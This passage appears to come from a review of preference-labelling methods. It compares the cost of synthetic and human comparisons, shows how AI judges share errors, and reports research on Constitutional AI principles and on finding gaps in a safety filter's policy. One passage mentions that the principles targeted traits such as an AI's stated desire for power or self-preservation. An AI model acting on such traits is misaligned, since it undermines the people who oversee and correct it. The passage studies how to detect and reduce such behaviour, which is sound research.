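Banerjee and colleagues compared the results of spending the same budget on human or synthetic comparisons. They priced human comparisons at $1.30 each, a figure taken from Anthropic's red-team data. Their synthetic comparisons cost about one cent each for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation.

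An 8-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic data by playing a randomly chosen persona, writing a conversation or a Reddit-style post, and producing two responses or summaries. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority vote decided the label. Judging made up more than 98% of the cost, at about 0.03 cents per vote on a helpfulness pair.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
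|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then applied DPO to the pairs. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged how often the trained model's response beat a reference response on 2,048 test prompts.

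Synthetic data matched or beat every human dataset at all five shared budgets, from $100 to $1,000, but spending more on it then stopped helping. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars for helpfulness and the first $100 for summarisation. At the largest synthetic budget, Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and its responses broke off mid-sentence more often. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the quality of the data limited the gains, since one small model wrote all the responses and one judge labelled them.

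The best human helpfulness data, from HelpSteer3, barely changed the models at budgets of up to $1,000. With 10,000 comparisons, which cost $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a 59% win rate with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human comparisons and took about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, to recover.

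Mixing human and synthetic comparisons did not help, but the researchers tried it only with a $13,000 budget, 95–99% of which went to human data. Even at 95%, synthetic comparisons for helpfulness outnumbered human ones, about 64,000 to 9,500. The researchers did not test a mixture in which people label only the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong.

Preference data from people was not always good either. In all three model families, models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit scores did worse than those without this training. A popular comment may be funny, or just well placed, without being helpful.

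### How far the budget result goes

These results are a good reason to start with synthetic data when training a small model on ordinary tasks. They do not show that a model judges better than a person, because the human and synthetic datasets differed in their prompts and responses as well as their judges. Comparing the judges alone would require people and a model to label the same pairs.

An AI judge also scored the results, and it could favour the same kinds of answers as the AI judge that labelled the training data. The researchers checked the scoring judge against two of themselves on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, its choices matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. These figures are reassuring, but with only 50 comparisons, each has a margin of error of more than ten points.

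Some of the gap in the summarisation result may also reflect the scoring rule. The judge's instructions made brevity close to decisive, and a summary longer than the post was supposed to lose to a shorter one. Models trained on the human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average, and those trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92.

The assumed price of a human comparison also matters. Banerjee and colleagues varied it from $1.00 to $1.60 and found little difference, but Liu and colleagues' estimates for chat comparisons start at ten cents. The 10,000 human comparisons that did best on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen would cost $1,000 at ten cents each, the same as the largest synthetic budget, and $17,500 at the $1.75 used in the worked budget.

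Finally, the test prompts for helpfulness came from the helpful half of Anthropic's data, so the experiment does not show whether cheap labels make a model less harmful.

### When every label has the same blind spot

The judge that labelled Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness pairs had a *self-consistency* of 92%, meaning that on average 92% of its 32 votes on a pair matched the majority. This measures how stable the judge is, not how often people would agree with it. A judge that always picked the longer response would have a self-consistency of 100%. Banerjee and colleagues make the same distinction, but they report human agreement only for the judge that did the scoring.

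Using several different models helps less than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models answer 1,000 questions with known answers. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k judges are worth when the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

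Judges also tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this led judges to consistently overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and that some also overestimated models from their own company. A developer that uses one model to grade another could conclude that training had worked when the two models just make the same mistakes.

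It is not clear why the errors coincide. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge from other vendors, and the two kinds still got many of the same cases wrong. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading of the rubric, unwritten conventions and similar training, but its data can't show which are responsible. A better-written rubric might fix the problem if the cause is unwritten conventions, but probably won't if the cause is similar training.

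Shared errors are worse for training than scattered ones because, as with biased human labels, more labels from the same judge only reinforce them. Some statistical methods are designed to account for shared errors. *JABER* (2026), for example, tracks both the possibility that judges agree because the label is correct and the possibility that they agree because they share a bias.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

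If people cannot list every harmful output, they might still be able to write down the principle that makes those outputs harmful. For the traveller with insulin, a developer could write "do not advise packing insulin in checked luggage". This covers every wording of that advice, which no set of comparisons could, but it doesn't cover other medicines. A broader principle, such as "prefer advice that is safe to follow", covers them all and so shortens the list, but it relies more on the judge's knowledge. A judge can apply it to insulin only if it has the information that insulin can freeze in the hold.

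In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether one general principle could replace several specific ones. The specific principles were written against five traits in a model's responses, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The general principle was roughly "do what's best for humanity", worded in nine ways. In the cleanest comparison, they kept the same questions and responses and changed only the principles that the feedback model used to label them.

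The reward model trained on the general idea recognised most of the bad traits nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles. It did worst on responses in which an AI insisted on having its own identity, scoring the harmless response higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good for humanity.

The most encouraging result concerned ordinary harms, such as toxic or illegal advice. The general principle did not mention these, and the researchers had not written its training questions to elicit them. Yet a 175-billion-parameter reward model trained on the general principle recognised such harms better than one trained on human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The test used 500 pairs on which four crowdworkers had agreed, so it left out the more disputed cases. Still, the result is evidence that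 a model trained on a general principle can recognise harms that nobody listed.

However, the principle was effective against the bad traits only at 175 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The results also depended on the training data. Kundu and colleagues generated 97,706 questions about a wide range of traits, and the reward model trained on these recognised ordinary harms better than one trained with the same principles on questions about the original five traits. Training also worked better when a small model wrote the responses than when a large one did, possibly because the small model's responses were more varied.

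Kundu and colleagues see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the model to interpret what is good for humanity. Its interpretation probably comes from its pre-training text and will reflect a particular culture, language and period. They also warn that a model trained this way can look harmless and still fail unpredictably. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares written principles with law, similarly argues that a general principle applies more widely, but that it is harder to predict how a judge will apply it.

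Specific rules have the opposite weakness. Anyone can read Mu and colleagues' rules and predict most of their effects, but the rules cover only the kinds of request that their writers thought of. Written principles remove the need to list every wording, and a broad one can reach some unlisted harms, but gaps remain in the rules, the prompts or the judge's knowledge. It is still easier to inspect a short text for gaps than 100,000 votes.

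### Finding the weak parts of a written policy

A developer with a written policy can use it to look for gaps. Zhang (2026), in *C-Instrument*, did this for a 4-billion-parameter safety filter, which only labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Zhang set out the policy as a grid, with a row for each topic, such as fraud or privacy, and a column for each way of asking. For each cell, a generator wrote pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe. In one pair, the safe prompt asks for the address of the Norwegian parliament and the unsafe one asks for the home address of a named co-worker.

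Zhang then tested each cell on examples that the filter had not seen, at several points during training, and calculated a score:

score = 1 − Σ(cell accuracy − average accuracy)² / Σ(1 − average accuracy)²

The sums run over the points at which Zhang tested the filter. A cell that keeps pace with the average scores close to 1. One privacy cell stayed at 80% while the average rose to 98%, and it scored −11.9, while the next-worst cell scored −0.33. The formula exaggerates such differences when the rest of the grid is nearly perfect, because the second sum becomes tiny, so it is better at finding a weak cell than at measuring how weak it is.

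Adding 187 untargeted examples to the privacy category did not change the filter's accuracy in that category. Zhang then looked at what the filter was getting wrong, such as questions about the personal details of fictional characters, and generated examples of those. Accuracy rose from 0.733 to 0.80. This fits the earlier evidence that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. But the gain could be as small as two more correct answers out of 30, and Zhang describes no control that matched the number of targeted and untargeted examples.

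Reinforcement learning on the full set of examples then made the filter less likely to block harmless prompts and more likely to miss harmful ones:

| Test | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, the main test | 22.4% → 12.8% | 2.5% → 3.0% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised attacks | 10.8% → 6.2% | 26.7% → 32.8% |
| ToxicChat, real conversations | 5.9% → 4.2% | 14.4% → 21.0% |

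On the main test, this looks like a clear improvement. The other two tests show that the filter had mostly become more permissive, and Zhang describes the change as moving along the trade-off instead of improving it. Suppose 1% of 100,000 prompts are harmful. At the ToxicChat rates, the new filter would block about 1,700 fewer harmless prompts and miss 66 more harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm those 66 prompts could do.

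Rewriting the policy can also create new problems. Zhang rejected one amendment because it reversed 4 of 60 settled decisions. Adding a topic on sexual content improved the filter's results on that topic but lowered its balanced accuracy on the whole grid from 94.4% to 91.6%, with the largest losses in privacy and discrimination. A developer that adds rules to fill gaps one at a time therefore has to retest the old rules after each addition.

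### What developers still pay people to judge

Methods that replaced some human votes with AI judges or written principles still relied on many others. Constitutional AI used no human labels for harmlessness, but it relied on people for all its helpfulness comparisons and for 42,496 of its red-team prompts. When Kundu and colleagues left out the human helpfulness data, their model became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues kept a reward model trained on human preferences because explicit rules suit some qualities better than others. It is much easier to write a rule that forbids slang in an essay than one for judging whether the essay is coherent.

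People also decide what the written principles should require. Mu and colleagues start from a policy that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on, and do not address how they should reach agreement. In one of their experiments, some annotators preferred replies to suicidal users that gave a US hotline number, which does not help users in other countries. A model would also follow a rule to give that number, so someone has to notice that the rule is wrong.

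Experts increasingly supply the standards used to test models instead of the labels used to train them. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on machine-written rubrics, then scored its answers to new health questions against expert-written ones. Training on Rubricon's rubrics gave better results than training on those from the strongest competing method. But the same language model graded answers in both training and the final test, so any errors it tends to make in applying a rubric could have affected both.

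Hakimi and colleagues likewise conclude that people remain essential as evaluators. GPT-5.2 labelled comments for about a tenth of a cent each, and classifiers trained on its labels did better than those trained on the smaller human set, but they needed the human labels to find this out. The other versions they tried, including Qwen3.5, too often marked comments about border control or economic competition as hostile.

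Checking AI labels against human judgments can cost more than the labels themselves. At one cent each, 100,000 AI labels cost $1,000, while having people judge 1,000 of the same pairs at $1.75 each costs $1,750. If the AI judge and the people agree on 80% of those pairs, the developer knows the true agreement rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. A blind spot that affects one pair in a thousand would probably appear no more than once in that sample, so the developer also needs to check high-risk topics separately. Those checks need to include pairs on which AI judges agree, because the judges can agree by making the same mistake.
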